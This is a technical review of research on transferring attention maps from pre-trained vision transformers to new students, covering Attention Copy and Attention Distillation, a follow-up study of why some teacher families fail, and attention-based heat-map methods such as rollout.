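Suppose the teacher's attention weights for three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A student that gives each token a weight of one third has a loss of 1.10. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.80, when the student's weights equal the teacher's. Li and colleagues combine these losses over heads and layers, multiply the total by a factor λ and add it to the ordinary classification loss. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

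### Results on ImageNet

The main teacher was a ViT-L with 24 layers of 16 heads each. It had been trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE) to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs, without using their labels.

| Training method | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning the teacher | 85.7% |
| Attention Copy | 85.1% |
| Attention Copy, maps from the fine-tuned model | 85.6% |
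| Attention Distillation | 85.7% |
| Distilled student and fine-tuned model combined | 86.3% |

Fine-tuning gains 2.7 points over training from scratch. Attention Copy gains 2.1 of those points, or 77.8%, although its maps come from a network trained only to fill in missing patches. Attention Distillation gains all 2.7 points.

The exact match depends on the settings, though. Li and colleagues distilled only the first 18 of the 24 layers, with λ = 3, and let the student learn its own attention maps in the last six. With λ = 1, the student reached 85.3%, or 85.1% when they distilled all 24 layers. The distilled student also trained for 200 rounds, compared with 100 for Attention Copy. Li and colleagues give no error bars but put the standard deviation between runs below 0.2 points, so the large differences are reliable, but the one between 85.6% and 85.7% is within the noise.

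### A random teacher, averaged maps and distilled features

The benefit of using a teacher's attention maps depends on what the teacher has learned. When Li and colleagues used a teacher with random parameters, accuracy fell to 72.7% with Attention Copy and 76.3% with Attention Distillation, both far below training from scratch. This rules out the possibility that any fixed set of maps would help, for example by leaving the student less to learn. Their pictures of the maps show that a random network spreads its attention evenly, so a student that copies it can hardly select particular parts of the image.

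They also averaged the teacher's maps in various ways before copying them.

| Maps averaged over | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary Attention Copy) | 85.1% |
| Layers | 82.7% |
| Heads | 82.2% |
| Receiving tokens | 79.9% |
| Images | 79.7% |

A single set of maps for all images performs worst, so summaries such as attention distance, which researchers usually average over many images, call for caution. Averaging the maps over heads lowers performance by 2.9 points, more than the advantage of the pre-trained maps over training from scratch.

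Li and colleagues also trained a student to match the teacher's residual stream instead of its attention maps. It reached 81.3%, 1.7 points below training from scratch. Attention maps seem to be much easier to transfer than features, at least for this teacher. Li and colleagues point out that features learned for reconstruction don't suit classification well, and that fine-tuning changes them considerably in the second half of the network. A student that has to imitate them can't make those changes. The low score therefore shows that these features are a poor target to imitate, but a network that is free to modify them may still benefit from them. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* repeated the comparison with a smaller MAE teacher and shorter training. In that setup, distilling attention gained 8.1 points and distilling features gained 2.2.

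### Whether the student rebuilds the teacher's features

The teacher's maps contain millions of numbers per image, which might be enough for the student to reconstruct the teacher's features. If so, the student would still be copying the features, only indirectly.

To check, Li and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the representations of two networks are. The two networks process the same images, and one subtracts the average vector from each set of representations. For each network, one then takes the dot product between the vectors of every pair of images a and b. With K_ab for these products in one network and L_ab in the other, the common linear version is

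CKA = Σ_ab K_ab L_ab / √(Σ_ab K_ab² × Σ_ab L_ab²)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high if both networks treat the same images as similar, for example by placing dogs near other dogs and far from cars. Individual coordinates don't have to agree, because rotating all the vectors of a network leaves their dot products unchanged.

By this measure, the students were no more similar to the fine-tuned MAE than an independently trained network was. Because the students were compared with the fine-tuned model rather than the teacher that supplied the maps, the comparison could miss a resemblance to the teacher. But the teacher and the fine-tuned model have very similar representations in the early layers, so the students are unlikely to closely resemble the teacher in those layers.

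Li and colleagues acknowledge that CKA can also miss information that two networks encode in different ways. They therefore compared predictions too, by averaging the class probabilities of the distilled student and the fine-tuned model. If the two had made identical predictions, accuracy would have stayed at 85.7%. It rose to 86.3%, so they make partly different mistakes. This means the student is not an exact replica, although two separately fine-tuned models would probably also differ a little.

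The CKA result supports the claim that the maps help on their own, but it also shows that the maps alone are not enough to work out which features a network uses. With Attention Copy, the teacher and the student have identical maps for every image, yet their features differ.

### Copying only some layers or heads

Li and colleagues next copied the maps of only some layers and let the student compute the others itself.

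| Layers copied | Starting from the first layer | Starting from the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| 12 | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 18 | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| 24 | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Using attention maps from more layers works better, and late layers help more than early ones. Li and colleagues conclude that a ViT can learn good low-level features by itself once it has guidance on how to combine them, but not the other way round. Another possible explanation is that late maps contain more of the information the teacher has extracted from the image, because it computes them from highly processed features.

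In the first row of the table, a student that copies nothing reaches only 76.1%, compared with 83.0% for normal training from scratch, presumably because the settings for Attention Copy don't suit a network that has to learn its own attention. Part of the rise in the table therefore makes up for unsuitable settings. Copying the first six layers adds five points to the 76.1%, but the result is still worse than normal training from scratch.

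The results for heads follow a similar curve. Copying the first 4 heads of each layer gives 77.2% accuracy, 8 heads give 81.2%, 12 give 84.8% and all 16 give 85.1%. Li and colleagues took the heads in their stored order, which has no particular meaning, so copying the most important heads first might reach the same accuracy with fewer.

### Queries, keys and values

The student can also copy just one of the three vectors that each head computes, rather than whole maps, and compute the other two itself.

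| Copied from the teacher | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Queries | 85.6% |
| Keys | 84.4% |
| Values | 84.4% |
| Queries and keys (equivalent to the maps) | 85.1% |

Copying the queries alone works better than copying the maps. Li and colleagues suggest that this leaves the student free to adapt its attention to the new task by learning its own keys. However, a student that distilled the queries alone, instead of copying them, reached just 81.3% accuracy. Copying queries led to higher accuracy than copying keys, even though the resulting maps were less similar to the teacher's, so the student doesn't need the teacher's exact maps. Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why copying queries works so well.

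Attention maps are difficult to compare because heads can divide the same work in different ways, giving very different maps but the same layer output. Li and colleagues give the example of a layer with two heads that averages the whole image. One head can attend evenly to everything while the other contributes nothing, or each can cover half the image, split either into top and bottom or into left and right.

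The result for values is harder to reconcile with the idea that pre-training mainly teaches routing. The student that copies the teacher's values receives none of its attention weights, yet still reaches 84.4%, recovering about half of the gain from fine-tuning. The attention maps are therefore not the only part of a pre-trained network that can transfer the benefit of pre-training.

This student computes its own attention weights, but the values they combine come from the teacher, so the student's own features affect other tokens only by changing those weights. It therefore resembles an elaborate classifier on top of the teacher's features, and its accuracy shows that those features contain a good deal of information about the class.

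Neither test fully separates attention from features, because the teacher's later values depend on its earlier attention, and its maps depend on its features. Distilling values can also work better than distilling maps. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective*, a student that distilled the values of DeiT, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for distilling its maps and 63.1% for the same short training from scratch.

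### Other teachers and model sizes

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with other teachers. MoCo-v3 learns without labels by comparing different views of an image, and FLIP learns from images and their captions. The models are ViT-L unless the table gives another size.

| Teacher | Scratch | Fine-tuning | Copy | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, ViT-B | 82.5% | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
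| MAE | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| MAE, ViT-H | 83.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| MoCo-v3 | 83.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| FLIP | 83.0% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B | 82.5% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 82.8% |

They take these results as a sign that the effect holds across training methods and sizes. That is fair for Attention Distillation, which beats training from scratch in every row, although by only 0.3 points with MoCo-v3 and DINO. Attention Copy is less consistent and does worse than training from scratch with MoCo-v3, DINO and the smaller MAE. The large gains come with the larger MAE models and FLIP, where fine-tuning also improves most on training from scratch.

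Maps from one teacher also combined poorly with features from another. A student that started with FLIP's parameters and received MAE's maps reached 83.2%, while one that started with random parameters and received the same maps reached 85.1%. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary because the training settings may not have suited students that were already trained. The results could also be explained by maps and features adapting to one another during pre-training.

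### Where the maps are not enough

The limits of attention transfer are clearer when the images change. Li and colleagues tested the ImageNet-trained MAE teacher on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs with many rare species. They also tested the models trained on ImageNet, without further training, on four other image sets: photographs that are hard for classifiers (ImageNet-A), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet-S), and a newly collected test set in the style of the original (ImageNet-V2).

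| Test set | Scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 49.7% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 75.9% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 64.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9% | 57.5% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-S | 38.0% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

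On iNaturalist 2017, fine-tuning gains 26.2 points, and copying the attention maps recovers 74% of that, nearly the same share as on ImageNet. The students still fall almost seven points short of fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues suspect that maps from a frozen teacher suit a new dataset less well. By the share recovered, though, the maps are about as useful as on ImageNet, and the gap is larger in points because fine-tuning gains more. On the 2018 version, however, copying recovers only 48%.

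Changing the teacher's training data had a similar effect. When the teacher was pre-trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, fine-tuning it on ImageNet still reached 85.2% accuracy, but Attention Copy reached only 83.1%, about the same as training from scratch.

The four ImageNet variants are more informative because the distilled student and the fine-tuned model are equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. The student scores lower on all four, by 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 2 to 3 points on the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained features contribute to robustness even where they don't improve ordinary accuracy.

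They also tested object detection on COCO with a ViT-B pre-trained on the same dataset. Average precision for the boxes around objects was 39.1 when training from scratch, 43.6 with Attention Distillation and 46.3 with fine-tuning. Transferring only the attention maps therefore provided a little over 60% of the gain from fine-tuning.

### Guiding a student and explaining a prediction

These experiments show that good attention maps for every training image can be enough for a new network to learn features that classify about as well as a fine-tuned network's. Analysing features alone would not reveal this, so the result supports the claim that the routing of information between patches is a distinct and valuable part of what a ViT learns.

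Attention Copy doesn't show that the maps explain why a trained network made a particular prediction. For any photograph, the student uses the same maps before its first training step as after its last, yet its accuracy rises from chance, about 0.1%, to 85.1%. The improvement comes entirely from changes outside the maps. One could also train two students with the same maps, one to name the animal in a picture and the other to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. Their answers would be unrelated despite the shared maps.

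The maps still determine where each head gets its information, which could be part of an explanation. Testing whether a prediction depends on this would require changing the trained student's maps while keeping its other parameters fixed. Li and colleagues changed the maps before training, so the rest of the network could adapt. Even with the useless maps of a random teacher, a student learned to classify 72.7% of images correctly. A student can also learn to ignore a head by making the head's projected values close to zero, however strong the attention in the copied map.

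This is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with language models, in which a simple network made better predictions when it used the attention weights of a trained one. Both tests show that the weights contain information another network can use, but neither shows how much the original network's predictions depended on them.

The experiment also doesn't separate the maps from the features that produce them. Attention Copy runs the full teacher on every image, with all its MLPs and patch representations, just to supply the maps. The benefit disappears when the teacher's parameters are random. Pan and colleagues found that queries and keys often match recognisable features, so a teacher's map can give the student information about which patches belong together, and the teacher has this information only because of its features. Li and colleagues write that pre-trained features are "not essential",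 which is right in the sense that the student doesn't have to inherit them, but the teacher needed them to compute the maps.

Attention Distillation weakens this objection, since its student runs without the teacher after training. But the student computes its maps from its own features, so it had to develop features that can produce maps similar to the teacher's. An analyst who wants to know why the student attends to a certain patch faces the same problem as with any other ViT.

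*REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) reports that attention maps from a pre-trained ViT can also guide the training of diffusion transformers, which generate images. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective* later found that the original result does not hold for all ordinary ViTs, since transfer to a standard student failed for 4 of the 11 model families it tested.

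## The same test on twenty pre-trained networks

Li and colleagues found that attention maps alone could pass on much of the benefit of pre-training, but they tested only a few kinds of teacher. Qin, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families of ViTs in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026). Teachers from seven families helped the student, but those from the other four left it worse off than a student that had no teacher.

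### Seven families help and four hurt

The student was always a standard ViT of the same size as its teacher (tiny, small or base). It started with random parameters and trained on ImageNet for 20 rounds, with the same settings for every teacher. Qin and colleagues averaged each result over three runs with different random seeds. Their baseline was the same student trained for 20 rounds without a teacher, and they counted a transfer as a failure if its average result was below this baseline.

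The helpful families were DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT (self-distillation with hidden patches), SigLIP2 (trained on images and text) and SAM (trained to segment images). The harmful ones were DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2 (trained to predict hidden parts of images). Each teacher consistently helped or consistently hurt across both transfer methods and all three runs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the small models, whose baseline was 63.1%.

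| Small teacher | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | +12.2 | +12.4 |
| iBOT | +11.9 | +12.1 |
| DINO | +11.1 | +12.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| DINOv2 with registers | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| DINOv2 | −3.2 | −1.5 |

The standard deviations between runs were below 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the split. Across all sizes, the results ranged from a gain of 13.9 points for the tiny DeiT to a loss of 5.1 points for the base-size DINOv2 with registers, both under Attention Copy.

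The gains look larger than they would after full training. A base-size student reached 69.0% without a teacher here, compared with 82.5% in Li and colleagues' longer training, so anything that speeds up learning produces a large improvement. Under the new definition, Attention Copy with the base-size MAE, DINO and MoCo-v3 would have counted as a failure even in that longer training. DeiT is a special case because it had already learned to classify the same images from the same labels.

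### Longer training and other images

Qin and colleagues extended Attention Distillation to 100 rounds for four small teachers to check whether harmful teachers only slow students down at first. Students of the two harmful teachers stayed below the baseline throughout. The researchers also trained students on iNaturalist for 20 rounds and tested the 100-round ImageNet students on the four shifted test sets that Li and colleagues had used.

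| Training and test images | No teacher | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 | 26.6% | +18.1 | +19.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 35.0% | +15.2 | +16.3 | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 40.1% | +16.7 | +15.5 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-A | 9.2% | +8.4 | +8.0 | −3.2 | −3.4 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-R | 35.9% | +6.4 | +6.9 | −3.1 | −3.7 |
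| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-S | 22.1% | +7.6 | +7.3 | −2.6 | −3.1 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNet-V2 | 63.9% | +5.5 | +6.0 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

The split is the same in every row. On ImageNet-V2, which most resembles the ordinary test set, DeiT's maps gave a lead of 5.5 points after 100 rounds, compared with 12.4 on ImageNet after 20. The test sets differ, but this suggests that the students without a teacher catch up somewhat. The students of the two DINOv2 models show no sign of catching up.

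The choice of loss doesn't explain the failures either, since three alternatives to cross-entropy gave the same pattern. Giving the attention loss more weight helped students of good teachers more and hurt students of bad teachers more.

### Parts that the student lacks

Qin and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in architecture. All four harmful families have parts that the standard student doesn't have.

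DINOv2, with or without registers, uses LayerScale, which multiplies the output of each attention and MLP step by a learned vector γ before adding it to the residual stream:

z′ = z + γ ⊙ attention(norm(z))

The symbol ⊙ means that each coordinate has its own multiplier. LayerScale originally served to stabilise the training of very deep ViTs.

CLIP normalises the token vectors an extra time, after adding the position embeddings and before the first layer. The paper calls this PreLayerNorm, which is confusing because a standard ViT already normalises the vectors before every attention and MLP step. The extra normalisation changes the residual stream itself, so all tokens enter the first layer at a similar scale.

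BEiTv2 uses LayerScale and also a relative position bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score depending on where the two patches lie relative to each other:

score_ij = q_i · k_j / √d + b(position of j relative to i)

Here q_i and k_j are the query and key. A 14 by 14 grid has 27 × 27 = 729 possible relative positions. A bias of 2 for "one patch to the left" multiplies that patch's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to a patch with no bias, whatever the two patches show.

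These parts also matter for interpreting the network. In DINOv2, one has to multiply the projected values by γ to find out how much a head adds to a token. In BEiTv2, part of each attention map comes from the bias, so an analysis of the query and key matrices like Pan and colleagues' would miss that part.

### Adding the missing parts untrained

To test their explanation, Qin and colleagues gave the student the parts of its teacher that it had lacked, but with fresh starting values instead of trained ones. This turned the loss into a gain for all four families. With the small DINOv2, the result rose from −3.2 to +13.7 points under Attention Copy and from −1.5 to +10.2 under Attention Distillation.

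Without a teacher, adding the parts lowered accuracy by 3.0 points for the small DINOv2 architecture, 2.3 for CLIP and 2.7 for BEiTv2. The researchers compared each student with a baseline of its own architecture, so these lower baselines account for some of the reported gains. Against the standard student's 63.1%, distilling from DINOv2 gained about 7 points instead of 10.2, which is still a clear reversal.

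BEiTv2 is the only teacher with two missing parts, and its student needed both.

| Added to the student of BEiTv2 | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4.5 | −1.7 |
| LayerScale | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Relative position bias | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Both | +17.9 | +10.2 |

This is the best evidence for the architectural explanation, because only the student changes while the teacher and training settings stay the same. The comparison between families is weaker evidence. Qin and colleagues looked for other properties that might separate the two groups and found a counterexample to each. DINO, SigLIP2 and MAE all help, although DINO learns by self-distillation like DINOv2, SigLIP2 learns from images and text like CLIP, and MAE learns from hidden patches like BEiTv2. SAM also helps, although its segmentation training used a dataset other than ImageNet. Attention sinks don't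 explain the split either, since DeiT has them too. The small DINOv2 also hurts its student, although Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patches only in the larger DINOv2 models.

Each counterexample rules out one property as the sole cause, but a combination of properties could still be responsible. Also, only four families are harmful, and two of those are versions of DINOv2. Qin and colleagues suggest that a better test would be to pre-train two teachers that differ only in the part in question. They leave this for future work, partly because the original training data of DINOv2 and CLIP are not public. Testing how a student with LayerScale learns from DeiT, which has none, would also help. If the mismatch is the cause, that student should do worse than a standard one.

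### Where the student's maps diverge

Qin and colleagues then measured how closely the distilled students had matched their teachers' maps. With T for the teacher's map and S for the student's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a row is

KL_i = Σ_j T_ij log(T_ij / S_ij)

This is the cross-entropy from Attention Distillation minus its lowest possible value, so it is zero when the rows are identical. In the earlier example, with teacher weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and student weights of one third each, it is 1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30.

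For the small DINOv2, CLIP and BEiTv2, the standard student matched the early layers almost perfectly, but the divergence rose sharply in the last three of the 12 layers. Adding the missing parts kept the divergence low in all 12. Qin and colleagues conclude that a student without these parts computes attention differently and therefore can't match the maps in the late layers.

For DINOv2, the student's difficulty must lie in finding the right parameters during training, because a standard ViT could compute exactly what a DINOv2 with LayerScale computes. Multiplying a head's output by γ has the same effect as multiplying the columns of its output matrix W_O by the same numbers, and the last matrix of the MLP can absorb its γ in the same way. For BEiTv2, a standard student may be unable to reproduce the attention maps exactly however long it trains, because BEiTv2's bias can give the table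 of scores a higher rank than queries and keys of 64 numbers allow.

The divergence may also be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. If the student did badly only because it couldn't match the last three maps, it should do better when it doesn't have to match them. Qin and colleagues tested removing that requirement, along with two other changes, with the small DINOv2.

| Treatment of the last three layers | Attention Copy | Attention Distillation |
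|---|---|---|
| Same as the other layers | −3.2 | −1.5 |
| Student learns its own maps | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Teacher's map from the ninth layer | +0.8 | −5.4 |
| Attention loss weighted ten times as heavily | – | −8.6 |

Letting the student learn its own late maps made the result worse. That student had to match only the first nine layers, which students normally match well, yet it still performed worse than a student without a teacher. Reusing the ninth layer's map removed the harm under Attention Copy but increased it under Attention Distillation. None of these changes helped nearly as much as adding LayerScale. The experiments consistently show that the architecture matters, but the reason remains unclear.

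### What the copy method copies

In Li and colleagues' Attention Copy, the teacher processes every image and the student uses the resulting attention maps. Qin and colleagues instead define the method as copying the teacher's "attention projection weights", parameters such as W_Q and W_K, and freezing them. Elsewhere they write as if the student had received the maps themselves. In their appendix, for example, they write that the student with added parts improves a great deal "with the same teacher maps".

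The two procedures give different maps. A student with the teacher's W_Q and W_K applies them to its own patch vectors, which differ from the teacher's because the student's MLPs start out random. Suppose a teacher's head matches "wheel" with "painted metal" along two directions. In a new student, those directions don't represent anything yet, so the head connects more or less arbitrary patches until the student learns to encode wheels and painted metal along them. The maps therefore change during training, whereas in the original experiment they stay the same throughout.

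The results for BEiTv2 suggest that the students computed their own scores. A student that receives finished maps has no scores, so a relative position bias would have no effect. Yet adding the bias to a student that already had LayerScale changed the result from −2.1 to +17.9 points. The differences between the baselines are far too small to explain this.

That student's final accuracy is also surprisingly high. Adding 17.9 points to its baseline of 66.3% gives 84.2% after 20 rounds, more than the 83.6% that Li and colleagues reached by fine-tuning all the parameters of a base-size MAE. BEiTv2 may be a better teacher, but the student may also have received more than the teacher's attention maps, especially if the frozen parameters included the value matrices. Qin and colleagues plan to release their code, which should show what they copied.

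If they did copy parameters, their Attention Copy results show whether one network can use another's attention parameters, and a failure doesn't show that the teacher's maps are useless. Attention Distillation avoids this problem because the student learns to match the teacher's maps in both studies. The case against the original finding therefore depends on the distillation results, where the losses are smaller: 1.5 points for the small DINOv2, 2.3 for the base-size DINOv2 and 1.7 for BEiTv2.

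### Attention parameters and MLP parameters

Qin and colleagues ran an experiment that comes closer to comparing routing with features. They copied either a teacher's attention blocks or its MLP blocks into a new network, initialised the rest randomly and trained all the parameters.

| Parameters loaded | DeiT, small | DINOv2, small | CLIP, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
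| Attention blocks | 71.7% (+5.7) | 63.7% (−1.6) | 69.4% (−0.9) |
| MLP blocks | 77.7% (+11.7) | 69.2% (+3.9) | 74.7% (+4.4) |

The MLP blocks helped with all three teachers, and more than the attention blocks did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that a ViT mainly learns routing in pre-training, because the experiment concerns parameters rather than maps. The loaded attention blocks receive vectors that random MLPs have altered, so they don't produce the teacher's maps. They also contain the value and output matrices, which determine what a head passes on. The MLP blocks also have about twice as many parameters. In a base-size model, the two MLP matrices of a layer hold 8 × 768² numbers and the four attention matrices hold 4 × 768².

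Loading DeiT's attention parameters into a new network gained 5.7 points, while distilling its attention maps gained 12.4 over a somewhat lower baseline. The maps reflect everything the teacher has computed about an image, including the work of its MLPs, whereas the attention parameters act on whatever vectors the new network supplies.

DINOv2's attention parameters hurt performance when loaded alone but helped when loaded with its MLPs. Loading both gave 71.0%, 1.8 points more than the MLPs alone. This fits the view that the two kinds of parameters adapt to each other during pre-training. The 0.9-point drop for CLIP deserves less weight. The two small networks differ by 0.7 points even with no loaded parameters, so minor differences in the setup may have about as large an effect.

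The harm from DINOv2 affects the whole attention step and isn't specific to the weights. When Qin and colleagues transferred only one of the three vectors from the small DINOv2 under Attention Copy, the student lost 5.2 points with the queries, 5.7 with the keys and 15.9 with the values. With DeiT, the student gained at least 15 points with each of the three. Qin and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the routing of information, but the values, which carry content, did the most harm.

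Distilling residual-stream features from the base-size DINOv2 into a standard student gained 1.7 points, whereas distilling the maps lost 2.3. When the student had LayerScale, the maps gained 9.5 points and the features 5.1. Which transfers better therefore depends on the student, and features can also be incompatible with it. Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found in *Distillation Dynamics* that matching a teacher's late features can harm a smaller student, because the student has too few coordinates to encode them as the teacher does.

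### Maps that outline objects well

To check whether the harmful teachers simply have worse attention maps, Qin and colleagues measured how well the maps locate objects. They used a score called MaxBoxAccV2 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects.

1. Take the class token's attention to the patches in one layer, average it over the heads and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
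2. Rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, keep only the areas above a threshold and draw a box around each connected area.
3. Count the photograph as correct if any of these boxes overlaps a true box well enough. Overlap here means the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover.
4. Find the threshold that gives the most correct photographs. Do this for required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and average the three results.

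| Base-size teacher | Effect on the student | Tenth layer | Eleventh layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | Helps | 84.8 | 81.1 | 79.9 |
| DINOv2 | Hurts | 70.1 | 82.7 | 69.8 |
| CLIP | Hurts | 58.2 | 65.1 | 68.9 |
| DeiT | Helps | 64.1 | 56.8 | 51.6 |

In the last layer, DeiT has the worst score of the four, but its maps help a student, while the better-scoring maps of DINOv2 and CLIP harm one. The ranking changes in earlier layers, but no layer's scores separate the helpful teachers from the harmful ones. Adding the missing parts to the students reversed the failures but didn't consistently improve their maps' scores.

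These four teachers show that a map can outline the object well and still be a poor guide for a standard student, but four is too few to show that localisation is unrelated to transfer. The score also covers very little of what the student has to match, because it uses only the class token's row, averaged over 12 heads, and leaves out the 196 rows for the patches.

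## Heat maps for a single prediction, from attention and from patch features

A heat map for a single prediction should show which patches the prediction depended on. It gives each patch a number for its contribution to one class, such as "goldfish". An attention map can outline an object well without showing these contributions. Researchers have built heat maps for single predictions from both attention weights and patch representations, so one can compare the two on the same task.

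### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers usually test a heat map by removing parts of the picture. For the deletion score, they remove the patches with the highest values first and record the probability of the class along the way. If the map is right, the probability falls early, so a small area under the curve is good. Suppose the probability is 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.6 after removing a third of the patches, 0.3 after two thirds and 0.1 after all of them. With straight lines between these points, the area is

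(0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 3 ≈ 0.467

where each number in brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities.

The insertion score instead starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the patches with the highest values first, so a larger area is better. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the area is 0.6.

Neither number means much on its own. Removing patches at random also lowers the probability. If it fell from 0.9 to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, the area would be 0.567, and the map in the example would be only 0.1 better than chance. The areas also depend on the model's confidence. Halving all four probabilities would halve the deletion area to 0.233 without changing how the map ranks the patches.

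The choice of correction can change whether heat maps appear to improve. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) scores heat maps for pruned ViTs, in which many parameters are zero. After distillation, the maps' advantage over a random order in the insertion test increased, but the insertion area divided by the model's confidence decreased. Papers also differ in how they fill in missing patches, so only scores from the same experiment are comparable.

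### Attention rollout

The simplest heat map is the class token's attention in the last layer. It shows which positions the class token drew on but not where their contents came from. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input.

1. Average the attention maps of all heads in each layer, which gives one table A per layer.
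2. Average this table with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, 0.5A + 0.5I, allows for the residual connection, through which each token keeps its own content.
3. Multiply the tables of all the layers, and take the class token's row of the product.

A network with two layers and two patches, a and b, shows the effect. The averaged attention weights are as follows.

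| Layer and receiving token | From class token | From a | From b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, patch b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the last layer, the class token gives patch a four times as much weight as patch b. After step 2, its row in that layer is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and the three rows of the first layer are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). Rollout therefore gives

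a: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.34

b: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.36

Patch b scores slightly higher because much of the information the class token receives from position a originally came from b. Each product is the weight of one path through the network, and the sum covers all the paths from a patch to the class token, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes.

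Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the prediction. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. On a larger model that judges film reviews, they used gradients instead of blanking out words, and the correlations were only 0.09 for the attention weights and 0.13 for rollout. They advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions.

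Rollout treats a token's attention weight as the amount of content it supplies, which ignores the length of the token's projected value. It also gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. Over 12 layers, the residual connections alone therefore leave a patch with only 0.5¹², or 1/4096, of its own content, less than the 1/197 it would get from an even spread over all tokens. Rollout thus builds in very strong mixing, whether or not the network mixes its patches that much.

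Rollout also doesn't depend on the class being explained, so it produces the same map for "dog" and "cat" when a picture contains both.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. Their method, Transformer Attribution, passes the prediction back through the network to calculate a relevance score for every attention weight, then combines these scores with gradients. A follow-up, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), kept the gradients but dropped the relevance scores, which turned out to be unnecessary. This simpler version, which one can call gradient-weighted attention, replaces rollout's table for each layer with

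U = I + average over heads of (∂p/∂A)⁺ ⊙ A

The gradient ∂p/∂A is the rate at which the class probability p changes as one attention weight increases. ⁺ replaces negative entries with zero, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Multiplying the results across layers gives the heat map, as in rollout.

Suppose two patches each have a weight of 0.4. If increasing the first weight raises the probability of "dog" at a rate of 0.5, the first patch gets a score of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If increasing the second weight lowers the probability, the second patch gets zero. For "cat", the reverse could be true. Removing negative entries keeps them from distorting the product, but it also hides evidence against a class.

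This method uses more than the attention weights. A head's output for token i is Σ_j A_ij u_j, so the gradient for one weight is

∂p/∂A_ij = g_i · u_j

where g_i is the gradient of p with respect to that output. Multiplying by A_ij gives g_i · (A_ij u_j), which is the effect of token j's actual contribution on the class, to a first approximation. The projected value is therefore already part of the calculation. An attention sink whose projected value is zero gets nothing, however large its weight. The success of this method is evidence for routing and content together.

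Later methods continue to add information about the class. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026), for example, uses gradients when propagating attention and reports the clearest improvements on larger ViTs.

### Adding the change in each token

Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Token Transformation Matters*, argue that attention-based methods overlook how a layer transforms the tokens. Their method, TokenTM, multiplies every attention weight on token j by

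w_j = (‖u_j‖ / ‖x_j‖) × exp(cos(x_j, u_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(x_k, u_k))

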